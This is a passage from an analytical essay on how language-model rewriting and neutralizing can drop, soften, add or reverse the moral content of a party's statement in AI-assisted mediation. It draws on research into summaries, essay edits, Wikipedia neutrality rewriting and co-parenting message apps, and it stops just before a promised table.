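A human mediator who turns "Ben betrayed us" into "you're hurt" is trying to change the conversation, while a rewriter that prepares Ana's submission for a weighing model should only pass on what she wrote in fewer or different words. But language models often change the moral content of a text even when nobody asks them to. Researchers have seen this in news summaries, in personal stories that models polished, and in essays that models were only supposed to correct for grammar.

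None of these studies used submissions to a mediator, and several measured style or sentiment instead of moral content. They are still the best guide to how a model rewrites text without instructions about tone from its designer.

### Four kinds of value drift

Value drift occurs when paraphrasing or summarizing a text changes its moral content. The table gives invented examples of four kinds.

| Kind | What changes | A rewrite of Ana's statement | A rewrite of Ben's reply |
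|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A value, accusation or demand disappears | "Ben left and clients followed him." | "The clients now work with Ben." |
| Softening | The judgment remains but is weaker | "Ana thinks Ben could have handled his departure better." | "Ben would prefer to go on working in design." |
| Addition | A judgment appears that the party did not make | "Ben ruthlessly exploited Ana's trust." | "Ben is defending his clients' fundamental freedoms." |
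| Reversal | The text now supports the opposite judgment | "Ana accepts that the clients were free to leave." | "Ben admits that the clients belonged to the firm." |

Softening is less damaging than loss, because Ben can still answer a weakened accusation. Addition may hurt Ana, though it may look harmless to her because it makes her case sound stronger. If the weighing model looks for evidence that Ben was ruthless and finds none, she may lose credibility over a word she never used.

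### Measuring what survives

The simplest measure is a count of moral words. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) used this measure in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, which they describe as the first study of whether AI-generated news summaries preserve moral framing. They used 400 news articles in which annotators had marked the words for events and actions and labeled 21% of those events as morally charged. The moral count is the number of charged words from the article that reappear in the summary, counting different forms of a word, such as "betray" and "betrayed", as the same word.

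A summary could keep many moral words and still change the mix of values, for example by keeping everything about fairness and dropping everything about loyalty. The researchers therefore also measured moral divergence. Each charged word belongs to one of ten categories, which are the positive and negative sides of the five original moral foundations. Let P be the share of the article's moral words in each category, Q the same shares for the summary, and M the average of the two, (P + Q)/2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then:

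JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The sums run over the ten categories, and a category with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no category in common.

Suppose Ana sends a longer submission with four moral words. "Betrayed" and "disloyal" fall under betrayal, and "stole" and "cheated" fall under cheating. The summary keeps only "stole".

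- P is ½ for betrayal and ½ for cheating, Q is 0 and 1, and M is ¼ and ¾.
- The first sum is ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾), or about 0.21.
- The second sum is log₂(1 ÷ ¾), or about 0.42.
- The divergence is half of their total, or about 0.31.

If the summary had kept "betrayed" and "stole", the divergence would be 0 even though half of the moral words were gone, so it makes sense to report the count too. Neither measure records who did what to whom. A summary saying that Ana betrayed Ben and stole his clients would score as well on both as one that got the accusation right.

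Lost and added values also need separate figures. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compare a model's reasoning with its final reply using formulas that could also be applied to rewrites. Survival would be the share of texts expressing a value whose rewrites still express it, and suppression would be the remainder. Emergence would be the share of texts without the value whose rewrites express it. If 40 of 100 submissions appeal to loyalty and 30 of their rewrites still do, survival is 75% and suppression is 25%. If 6 of the other 60 rewrites also appeal to loyalty, emergence is 10%. Rakshit and colleagues also have a model record whether a text encourages or discourages each value, which would catch some rewrites that reverse the original's position.

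### How much moral language a summary keeps

Liscio and colleagues had three models summarize news articles in no more than 200 words, using five instructions. The plain instruction asked only for a summary. The other four also asked the model to preserve the author's moral framing, and three of those told it to keep as many morally charged words as possible. For these three, the model either picked out the words itself, received a list predicted by a smaller model trained on human annotations, or received the annotators' own list.

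The table shows results for Llama-3-70B on 60 test articles, which contained about 19 moral words each. Readers and experts rated how well the summaries preserved moral framing, from 1 to 5. The last column is the share of comments on each kind of summary in which experts said the summary added moral framing.

| Instruction | Moral words kept | Moral divergence | Readers' rating | Experts' rating | Comments on added framing |
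|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 5.85 | 0.26 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 2.6% |
| Preserve the moral framing | 6.49 | 0.24 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 14.3% |
| Keep moral words the model picks out | 7.31 | 0.23 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 23.4% |
| Keep moral words predicted by a trained model | 8.75 | 0.21 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2.4% |
| Keep moral words marked by people | 10.02 | 0.17 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 16.7% |

The plain summaries kept about 31% of the moral words. A short summary has to drop most words of every kind, so this does not mean that the model avoided moral language. Using the list marked by people raised the figure to 53%, with little or no decline in quality on automatic tests of accuracy.

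The 62 American crowd workers first highlighted the passages they considered morally framed, then rated how well each summary preserved them. Keeping 71% more moral words raised the average rating by only 0.18 points. The gain was statistically significant, but among summaries written under the same instruction, those that kept more moral words did not receive higher ratings. Training a rewriter to maximize the number of moral words it keeps could therefore raise that number without preserving much more of what readers see as moral framing.

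Eight researchers in media and communication, who rated the summaries of 24 articles, saw a bigger difference. They mainly complained that the plain summaries had lost moral framing. With some of the other instructions, they often complained that the model had added its own framing. One summary described revelations as "a blow for the Trump campaign", which the article had not said. One expert objected that another summary had dropped the article's speculative tone and presented everything as fact. A rewriter that did the same to Ana's submission would present her allegation as a finding.

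An instruction to preserve moral framing may have created more of it because models are bad at finding the moral words by themselves. The lists they made matched the human annotations much less well than the trained model's did, so they may have treated neutral passages as moral ones. The role the researchers assigned is a less likely explanation. Every instruction except the plain one told the model that it was "a moral expert", which may have encouraged it to moralize, but the summaries based on predicted words used the same role and drew almost no complaints about added moral framing.

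An instruction to keep moral words would also favor Ana, whose accusation rests on single words, over Ben, whose case rests mostly on whole phrases. A rewriter working from a list of such words might keep her labels but find few listed words in his reply.

Quotation avoids part of this problem. Summaries written to preserve moral words averaged between 3.3 and 4 quotations, versus 1.15 in plain summaries. When a summary puts "betrayed" in quotation marks and attributes it to Ana, the reader can at least see that the judgment is hers.

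### Reversed values and changed conclusions

The clearest reversals come from an early model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had done little to align. Researchers from several countries tested it in 2021, and *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The researchers chose laws, speeches and philosophical texts whose values differed from those most common in the United States, asked the model to summarize them, and discussed as a group whether the values had changed.

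One text was an Australian firearms law, which treats gun ownership as a privilege secondary to public safety. Four of the six summaries preserved this value reasonably well. Another reversed it, warning of "the end of the right to self-defense" and urging Australians to get their representatives to vote against the bill.

The model did worse with a passage in which Simone de Beauvoir mocks the average Western man's ideal of a woman who resists him just enough to make her surrender flattering. Six of nine outputs changed the passage's values. One contained the claim that women find nice men boring and are attracted to dangerous ones. In a 2015 speech, Angela Merkel based Germany's treatment of refugees on its constitution, and 10 of 20 outputs departed from her position. In one, the speaker favored limiting immigration. Documents from the United Nations and UNESCO were more stable, possibly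 because many countries had negotiated their wording.

These numbers are small, the researchers picked texts likely to cause trouble, and the model no longer exists. The study is mainly useful as a historical record of what a model did before developers had trained it extensively to follow instructions. Johnson and colleagues argue that GPT-3 replaced unfamiliar values with ones common in its training data, 93% of which was in English. They describe its outputs as favoring autonomy, individual rights and markets. A rewriter with the same tendency would suit Ben, who appeals to free choice and his right to earn a living, better than Ana, who appeals to loyalty.

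Newer models can still change what a writer concludes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to grammar correction only.

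One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps" but still concluded that America was not ready, so the edited argument contradicted itself. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, kept another student's conclusion in favor of the cars but reduced a list of objections to an admission that the technology was imperfect.

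Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed conclusions in this way, but they give examples rather than a count, and the experts' comments may have prompted some of the changes. The evidence about wording is firmer. When asked for minimal edits, the models cut the share of pronouns by 31% to 56% and raised the share of adjectives by 40% to 87%, while the students' own revisions usually changed the share of any type of word by less than 5%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of each draft and its revision was typically 0.2 to 0.3 for the students. It averaged 0.48 for general revisions by Claude Haiku, which altered the essays least of the three models.

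An error like the one in the grammar edit would matter most to a party who argues by comparison or makes concessions. If Ana writes that Ben was free to leave but not to take the clients, a small error could make her concede the point in dispute. The rewriter has fewer chances to get the logic wrong when a party makes a single blunt accusation.

### When a model helps to write the statement

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to each write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of these let the model write much of the text, while the others used it for information or advice, or not at all. Another model then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral.

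The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without access to a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of essays were neutral among people without access, about 51% would be among the heavy users. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to rely on the model. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, which would explain part of the difference.

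Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written alone. This is worrying for a mediation system that asks parties to approve a text, because Ana might be content with a fluent draft that no longer takes her side. A complaint that takes no position gives the mediator nothing to weigh, though a neutral answer may be the most sensible one to a question about money and happiness.

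Value drift can also begin before the mediator receives anything. If Ana drafts her submission with a chatbot and Ben writes his own, hers may already be softened when it arrives, and comparing it with the mediator's rewrite would not detect this.

### Why a similar text can carry a different judgment

Developers often check a rewrite by measuring its embedding similarity to the original. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists, treated as vectors, and equals 1 when the directions are the same.

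van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, used this check on rewrites of 300 personal stories by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and included oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. Each model received three instructions: to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, or simply to rewrite it. On average, GPT-5.4's rewrites scored 0.90 for similarity to the originals, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84, while random pairs of texts scored 0.22. van Nuenen concludes that the models changed mainly the style of the stories and not their content.

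But the same experiment found that when models were told to improve a story, its narrator came across as more distant from what had happened to them and gave fewer explicit reasons. The models used fewer causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" (d = −0.47) and more abstract nouns such as "situation" (d = 0.58). They also added phrases like "looking back" (d = 0.49) and reduced the share of clauses about doing or perceiving something (d = −0.31).

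In a dispute, such changes could remove a moral claim or the reason for it. "Ben owes us the fees because he promised not to approach our clients" contains both. "Looking back, the situation with Ben was a painful breach of trust" describes the same quarrel but omits the promise and the demand for the fees. The study did not test for this kind of loss, and a rewriter can delete "because" and still give the reason in a separate sentence. The result therefore suggests that reasons may disappear, but does not show how often they do.

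A high similarity score cannot rule out a change in moral content. Random pairs of stories are an easy comparison, since any version of Ana's complaint will resemble the original more than it resembles a stranger's story about a road trip. An embedding also represents a whole passage at once, so changing one word usually has little effect on it, even when an accusation depends on that word. In the GPT-3 tests, one French output repeated de Beauvoir's passage almost exactly but inserted a negation, so that the ideal woman no longer submitted freely. Another copied the passage and added that the text was a call to rape. Johnson and colleagues did not calculate similarity scores, but both outputs would presumably have received very high ones.

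Summaries of broadcast interviews show the same problem on a larger scale. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or older models summarize 1,000 interviews. The average similarity between the summaries and each third of the original was 0.82 to 0.85, but 22% to 26% of the summaries differed from the interview in overall sentiment, which another model had classified as positive, neutral or negative.

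Whether a rewrite counts as similar to its source also depends on the comparison, since it can be close compared with unrelated texts but far compared with careful human edits. Abdulhai and colleagues used essentially the same embedding model as van Nuenen and concluded that language models do change meaning. They compared the models' revisions of student essays with the students' own revisions. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models moved them further and mostly in one direction, into a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays.

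### Informal and formal writers

In *Voice Under Revision*, the models changed stories by different amounts depending on how formal the originals were. They cut contractions such as "can't" most from transcripts of speech (d = −1.15), less from Reddit posts (d = −0.53) and hardly at all from written recollections (d = −0.11). Twelve of the 13 style features the study tracked changed in the same direction in all three sources.

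If Ana dictates her complaint into her phone and Ben's lawyer drafts his reply, the rewriter will probably change her text more than his, because the lawyer's prose already resembles the rewriter's output. This could help Ana if the model weighing the dispute favors polished prose, since it would be less likely to prefer Ben's text for its style. It could also hurt her if she gives her reasons in a long, untidy sentence and some are lost when the rewriter condenses it. Ben's arguments are more likely to survive intact.

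Asking models to preserve the author's voice helps only partly. It reduced the average size of the stylistic changes by 32% and almost stopped the models from cutting clauses about actions, but they still removed causal connectives and added retrospective phrases.

Telling a model to preserve the narrator's voice can even lead it to add praise. One narrator had messaged a stranger who seemed upset and was happy to have "made someone's day better". Claude, given this instruction, called it "a small, unplanned moment of kindness". The narrator had described only the act and how it felt, and Claude added the praise. If a party to a dispute described helping a business partner in plain terms, an AI mediator might add similar praise, and the other side would have good reason to object.

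### Why models both soften and add framing

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. The systems ranged from small older models to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. Larger models often framed the news more than people did when summarizing the same articles. This seems to contradict the evidence from neutral essays and distant narrators, which suggests that models make writing milder.

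A summary counted as framed if it presented the event through a particular interpretation, for example by using evaluative words or assigning responsibility. Three language models voted on each summary, and experts checked a sample of 320. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries the models had labeled framed and 16.3% of those labeled unframed. The researchers used these two rates to correct the totals. If the models flagged 60 of 100 summaries, the corrected estimate would be 0.6 × 77.8% + 0.4 × 16.3%, or about 53%. Human summaries of political news had roughly that rate, and nearly all of the more capable models exceeded it. For health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too.

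In one example, a person summarized an article by saying that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model wrote that the country had been hit by "a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". The model added a moral label, "scandal", and left out the fact that might have justified it. If a rewriter did this to Ana's submission, it would add a manipulative label she had not used.

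This finding is compatible with the evidence of softening, partly because the studies make different comparisons. Liscio and colleagues compared models' summaries with the original articles, while Pastorino and Moosavi compared them with summaries written by people. If an article contains ten morally charged words, a model's summary two and a human summary none, the model has removed most of them but still uses more than the person did. Framing is also broader than moral framing, so the figures for the 27 systems include cases with no moral judgment.

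Another possibility is that models pull every text toward the same typical style. Claude Sonnet's rewrites of personal stories varied less than the originals on 45 of the 58 stylistic features that van Nuenen compared. If moral tone changes in the same way, rewriting should make heated texts milder and bland ones more charged.

The interview summaries fit this pattern. Depending on the model, 8.9% to 13.1% of them were neutral summaries of negative interviews, and 7.3% to 8.6% were negative summaries of neutral interviews. Almost none were positive summaries of negative interviews. Some of these changes may not be real, because a borderline text can receive a different label by chance. Sentiment is also only a rough guide to moral content, since someone can make a serious accusation calmly.

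Models may also remove pronouns while adding emotional language. When they made general revisions to the student essays, they used far fewer pronouns, but positive words became 37% to 54% more frequent and negative words 24% to 38% more frequent. The personal stories changed similarly, with 9% fewer first-person pronouns and 14% more emotion words. A rewritten submission could therefore sound as emotional as the original even though less of the emotion is the party's own.

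The direction of the change can also vary with the language. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve short arguments and student essays. The English texts became more negative in tone and the German ones much more positive. Huber and Niklaus scored sentiment differently in the two languages, which may account for part of the contrast, and they used models from 2024 or earlier. But if a mediator receives one submission in English and the other in German, a model that rewrites both may still change their tone differently.

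If a model rewrites Ana's and Ben's statements in the same moderate tone, it could change who sounds wronged. It might report that "Ana feels that Ben's departure was unfair to the firm" and that "Ben stresses his clients' fundamental right to choose and his own right to support himself." Each sentence could pass as a reasonable summary, but the first reduces Ana's accusations of betrayal and theft to a feeling about unfairness, and the second adds a "fundamental right" to Ben's plain reply. The new versions may be closer to the truth if Ana was exaggerating, but if she can prove that Ben broke a promise, they understate a sound complaint and strengthen Ben's reply.

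## Rewriting a statement in a neutral tone

Designers can control a submission's tone by telling the rewriter to be neutral. Most research on this instruction uses Wikipedia, whose editors regularly remove opinions from articles and note why. Models are fairly good at removing charged words from such text. But writers' opinions rarely belong in an encyclopedia, whereas Ana's opinion that Ben wronged the firm is why she wrote to a mediator.

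### How neutralizing works

The procedure usually has four steps, although a language model may do several of them at once.

1. Detect the charged words or phrases.
2. Classify the bias, for example as a loaded description or as wording that treats a disputed claim as true.
3. Delete the phrase, replace it with a milder one, or attribute it to the person who holds that view.
4. Check that the new sentence is neutral and keeps the content of the old one.

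Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, defined neutral rewriting as a task for software. They collected about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an editor made them more neutral. In a sample of 500 pairs, 58% of the edits concerned framing, meaning one-sided words. One editor replaced "pilfered from" with "based on" in a sentence about two video games, which removed an accusation much like Ana's "stole". Another 25% concerned how believable a statement sounds, as when an editor replaced "revealing" with "alleging" in a description of books about a conspiracy. Most of the rest concerned assumptions about groups, such as that all programmers are men.

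The researchers built two systems. In the first, a detector gives each word a probability pᵢ of being biased. An editing model represents each word as a list of numbers, hᵢ, and the system adjusts that list before the model writes the new sentence:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + pᵢv

The list v is the same for every word and acts as a learned signal that the word needs changing. A word with a probability near 0 gets almost none of this signal, so the model tends to copy that word. The second system rewrites the sentence without a separate detector.

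Pryzant and colleagues tested both systems on 1,000 sentences in which an editor had changed a single word. The two-stage system matched the editor's version exactly 46% of the time, and the direct system 45%. These figures understate the systems' performance, because many of their other edits were also neutral. Crowdworkers then compared sentences before and after editing, rating the change in bias from −2 to 2 (lower is less biased) and the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

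| Editor | Change in bias | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | −0.55 | 1.13 |
| Two-stage system | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| Direct system | −0.42 | 0.76 |

Of these three, the one that removed the most bias also changed the meaning most. This is not a fixed rule, since raters often disagreed about meaning, and some older systems changed it more than the editors did while removing less bias. But it suggests that even careful people cannot always remove bias from a sentence without changing its meaning.

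The choice of replacement also affects how much of the meaning survives. The researchers could choose which word the two-stage system changed. In one sentence it replaced "assassination" with "killing", and when they selected "massacre" in the same sentence, it wrote "incident". A reader who sees "killing" still knows that someone caused a death, but "incident" does not imply that anyone died.

### How well models apply Wikipedia's rules

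A designer can now give a general-purpose model Wikipedia's neutrality policy and ask it to follow the rules. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium, which are now old models.

The models were poor at detecting bias. When asked whether a passage was the biased version or the editor's neutral one, they were right 58% of the time on average and 64% with the best prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the policy in the prompt made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of the passages biased when it was given no examples, while Mistral-Medium tended to miss bias. Whether a mediator flags Ana's words could therefore depend on which model it uses.

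GPT-4 did better when it only had to rewrite passages that editors had already flagged. Over 800 rewrites, it removed on average 79% of the words that the editors had removed (its recall). But only 37% of the words it removed were ones that the editors had also removed (its precision). When a plain prompt also told it to change only what was necessary, precision rose from 37% to 47%, but recall fell from 77% to 67%.

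GPT-4 also added more words than it removed. Excluding common words such as "the", it added about eight words per passage and removed six, while the editors added one or two and removed two or three. Most additions were harmless, but some edits changed a stated reason. According to one article, residents of Java "unfortunately" rarely used a language because they thought it was out of date. The editor changed only the word "unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions attributed the decline to "changes in linguistic preferences", which leaves out what the residents thought. In a dispute, a party's reason for a complaint often contains a judgment like the residents' view of the language.

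Ordinary readers nevertheless preferred GPT-4's rewrites to those by Wikipedia editors. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 Americans pairs of rewrites without revealing who had written them. The participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. They thought each kind of rewrite removed more information than neutrality required in roughly 40% of cases. The editors did not rate the rewrites, and they might have judged GPT-4's extra changes more harshly. The participants were also not reading rewrites of their own complaints, in which a missing accusation would be easier to notice.

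### Newer tools and their checks

*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that flags biased phrases and gives the type of bias, a severity score, an explanation and a suggested replacement for each. It also rewrites the whole text. A mediator could show Ana this list and let her object to individual changes. The researchers recommend this kind of human review and warn that their smaller models may miss subtle framing.

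Two versions were tested on 350 samples from news media, half of them biased, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The smaller version caught 85% of the biased words and the larger one 71%. But the larger version left neutral text alone more reliably and had a lower fabrication rate, 3.6% compared with 5.3%. Each removed about 60% of the bias, according to the judge's scores. The larger version seems safer for a mediator, because a leftover harsh word probably does less damage than an invented one.

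Whether a rewrite counts as good depends on how the checker defines content. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) instructs a model to grade rewrites of Wikipedia sentences, with separate scores for fixing the bias, preserving content and tone. A rewrite fails if it replaces one neutrality problem with another that is about as serious, a rule that would catch some of the framing that models add. Rewrites that remove, contradict or invent key factual content get the lowest score for preservation. "Ben left and clients followed him" might pass all of these checks even though it omits Ana's accusation, because the accusation is not a fact in the encyclopedia's sense.

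A length limit can also affect the result. *TSM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written text on Wikipedia, includes a prompt to make a passage more neutral with as few changes as possible and within a maximum number of words. The limit is a sensible way to prevent padding, but it favors deleting attributions such as "Ana says that", which add to the word count.

### Deleting a judgment or attributing it

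Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts. An editor can follow this rule by deleting the opinion or by reporting who holds it. For example, when an article stated that a new downtown would bring a revival, an editor added that "its promoters hope" it will. This edit keeps the prediction and shows readers who is making it.

A neutral rewrite can attribute a claim or remove it, as one of Ashkinaze and colleagues' examples shows. The original text said that a clinic "can treat" many conditions. In one version, GPT-4 wrote that the clinic "claims to treat" them, which keeps the assertion without endorsing it. In another, it wrote that the clinic "provides services" for them, which drops the assertion that the treatments work. Either might do for an encyclopedia, but a mediator who read only the second version would not know that anyone had made the claim, and so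 would have no reason to ask for evidence.

Attribution turns Ana's statement into "Ana says Ben betrayed the firm." This sentence is accurate even if Ben did nothing wrong, because it reports only what she says. It also preserves her accusation for the mediator to weigh. However, the word "betrayed" remains in the weighing model's input, and its emotional force may still affect the output even though the judgment is attributed to Ana.

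Neutralizing software may also delete a judgment even when the text attributes it to a source. One passage in *Seeing Like an AI* reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged the passage as biased for presenting an opinion as fact, although the passage attributed the opinion to the advertisement. If a mediator ran a similar detector on "Ana says Ben betrayed the firm", the detector might flag "betrayed" and remove the word that the previous step was meant to preserve.

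The verb of attribution also needs care. "Ana claims" sounds more doubtful than "Ana says", while "Ana reveals" implies that she is right. When Pryzant and colleagues ran their systems on news headlines, both replaced the verb in "Zuckerberg claims" with a more neutral one, "stated" or "says". A rewriter that wrote "Ana claims" and "Ben explains" would favor Ben even if it kept everything else. But if Ben has admitted that he solicited the clients, "Ana alleges that he solicited them" makes an agreed fact sound uncertain. Pryzant and colleagues suggest adding fact-checking for a similar reason, since a word like "exposed" may be fair when the thing exposed is true.

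### A writing assistant for separated parents

People in family disputes already use neutral rewriting on a commercial scale. Separated parents use the OurFamilyWizard app to exchange messages and share calendars and expenses. According to the app's *How do I use Writing Assistant?*, a tool called ToneMeter first highlights phrases the parent may want to reconsider. Writing Assistant then suggests a rewrite in a considerate, casual, neutral, direct or professional tone, which the parent can accept, edit or ignore.

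OurFamilyWizard's *Tonemeter & Writing Assistant* promises that the tool "Doesn't change your meaning" and "Doesn't delete important details." The company's *AI with Intention* (2025) makes a weaker promise, that the tool preserves a message's "core themes". The company also wants the rewrites to focus on good decisions for the children, which can conflict with keeping the meaning.

Suppose a father writes, "You promised to pick up Leo at five and left him outside the school for an hour. You don't care about him." A calm, child-centered version might be, "Could we agree on a plan for when one of us is running late?" This removes the insult, but it also leaves out the broken promise and the hour Leo spent outside the school. A considerate tone may carry another risk, since Huber and Niklaus note that a shift toward positive language could turn an argument against something into an argument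 for it.

The father can reject this version. But if he sends it, the app keeps only that version and does not log whether he used Writing Assistant. The company advertises that the tool helps produce court-admissible records of constructive communication. A judge who reads the record would see a cooperative father and might never learn that he had a serious complaint about the mother.

In its press release, OurFamilyWizard reports that 90% of users found the tool's rewrites helpful during a six-month trial, in which it rewrote over 10,000 messages for 2,500 parents. The company does not report how often a rewrite dropped an accusation or a detail, or what the other parent thought of the messages.

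Independent research offers little reassurance, and none of it seems to test the promise about meaning. For *Popular post-separation parenting smartphone apps* (2023), Smyth, Payne and colleagues had 30 Australian family mediators play hostile former couples while testing nine apps. They ran the tests in 2022, before OurFamilyWizard introduced its AI rewriter. The mediators rated all nine apps between "Poor" and "Fair" overall, and gave OurFamilyWizard the lowest median score for ease of sending messages, 6 out of 10. Smyth and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown these apps to be effective or safe in everyday use, even though some judges order parents to use them.

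The Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information* warns that the older ToneMeter, which scored a draft but did not rewrite it, "may offer some false hope". Parents could ignore ToneMeter's warning and send an abusive message anyway, but many mediators believed the tool prevented this.

TalkingParents, a competing app, has a similar scanner that flags language that may feel "blaming, defensive, or hostile". Grouping blame with hostility makes sense if the aim is to avoid a quarrel, but a parent with a justified complaint has to blame someone.

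### What a change of tone does to the other side

A calmer message might still help the sender if it makes the other side more willing to make concessions. Hagedorn and Klinger (2026), in *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, report three experiments on this with people in the United Kingdom. In the first two, 1,532 people imagined negotiating with a shop over a bicycle repair and wrote the shop a one-sentence message. An assistant then advised them either to sound friendlier to make a good impression or to sound more assertive to get a better offer, but left the rewriting to them.

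For some participants, an AI classifier identified the tone of their message and the assistant recommended a different one. Others received advice that was not based on what they had written. In the first experiment, 57% of the people given AI-based advice changed their message, compared with 36% of the others. In the second, the figures were 58% and 40%. People did not prefer friendly advice, as the researchers had expected them to, and in the second experiment they were somewhat more likely to revise when told to sound assertive.

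In the third experiment, 408 people took the role of the shop and each rated ten of these messages on nine-point scales, without knowing that an assistant had been involved.

| Advice to the sender | What the recipients rated | Original | Revised after AI-based advice | Revised after other advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendlier | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
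| Sound more assertive | Would make concessions | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The friendlier messages made a better impression, as the researchers had predicted. The assertive ones made recipients less willing to make concessions, although earlier research had found that anger can extract them. The concessions were hypothetical. Senders could also change the content of a message as well as its tone, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wording. They did not have to convey an accusation like Ana's.

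Still, if Ben reacts as these recipients did, a calm version of Ana's complaint should make him more willing to pay. But the weighing model needs the accusation. A mediator could send Ben a gentler version and give the model a fuller one, but then Ben could not answer the accusation being weighed against him, because he would not see it. It seems fairer to show Ben and the model the same text, and to remove insults but not accusations.

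### Ana's sentence, neutralized

Deletion works well for words like "unfortunately", because the sentence is complete without them. Ana's judgments are in her verbs, so a rewriter that deletes "betrayed" and "stole" has to supply some other event in their place. One of Pryzant and colleagues' systems had a similar problem when it changed a man's "exploitation of leased labor" to his "actions of leased labor", where the Wikipedia editor had written "use".

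The table compares three ways of neutralizing Ana's sentence, and a fourth that combines attribution with milder words.

| Method | Result | Can a reader tell what Ana accuses Ben of? | Who seems to have made the first move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Ben left the firm and clients followed him. Ana wants repayment." | No | The clients |
| Substitution | "Ben left the firm and took clients with him. Ana wants repayment." | Only by guessing from her demand | Ben |
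| Attribution | "Ana says that Ben betrayed the firm and stole its clients, and that fairness requires him to repay it." | Yes, disloyalty and theft | Ben, according to Ana |
| Attribution with milder words | "Ana says that Ben wronged the firm over its clients, and that fairness requires him to repay it." | Partly; she thinks he did wrong, but not what kind of wrong | Unclear |

The first two versions sound equally neutral but imply different things about whether Ben approached the clients, which neither party has addressed. They also give no reason for Ana's demand, so a mediator might mistake it for an opening bid and propose splitting the difference.

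Attribution preserves the most, but "its clients" leaves unclear whether Ana or the mediator is describing them as the firm's. Quoting her words ("stole our clients") would settle that. The version with "wronged" avoids both labels and keeps her appeal to fairness, but a mediator who reads it has to ask Ana what the wrong was. That may be reasonable if she is available to answer, but a problem if the model moves straight to a proposal.

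The rewriter also needs to attribute Ben's reply to him, although it contains no harsh words for a detector to flag. If the rewriter attributes only the flagged phrases, the weighing model will treat Ana's case as her own claim and Ben's as common knowledge.

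## Turning a statement into explicit moral premises

Attribution keeps Ana's accusation in the text, but "Ana says that Ben betrayed the firm" leaves out her reasons. A system could instead rewrite her statement as an argument, with separate lines for the facts she alleges, the norm she relies on, the conclusion she draws and the remedy she wants. Ben can then dispute one line without disputing the others. He might agree that partners owe each other loyalty but deny that he approached the clients, or admit that he approached them but deny that he owes any money.

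Turning a statement into explicit moral premises is harder than changing its tone, because people rarely state the norm they rely on. A language model can write a plausible norm that would support almost any argument, but the party making the argument may not hold that norm.

### Finding what a party left out

An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example "You should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain." The conclusion does not follow from the forecast alone, but it does follow when the rule "if the report predicts rain, take an umbrella" is added.

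Leaving out a premise that seems obvious saves time, but the premise can be false. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) discuss a speaker who refuses the COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day. This reason depends on the premise that the vaccine causes infertility, which the speaker has not stated and so has not had to defend.

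Stating a premise openly seems to make people more critical of it. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study of Italian campaign slogans by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues, in which voters mostly didn't challenge implied claims, such as that the left would open the borders. When pilot versions of the slogans stated the same claims outright, people objected at once. Ben, too, may be more likely to challenge the norm behind "betrayed" if he sees it written down.

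The method has five steps.

1. Find the conclusion, including any remedy the party asks for.
2. Find the reasons the party gives for it.
3. Supply the missing premise that connects the reasons to the conclusion.
4. Check that the conclusion now follows.
5. Mark everything that the party did not say.

The table applies these steps to Ana and Ben.

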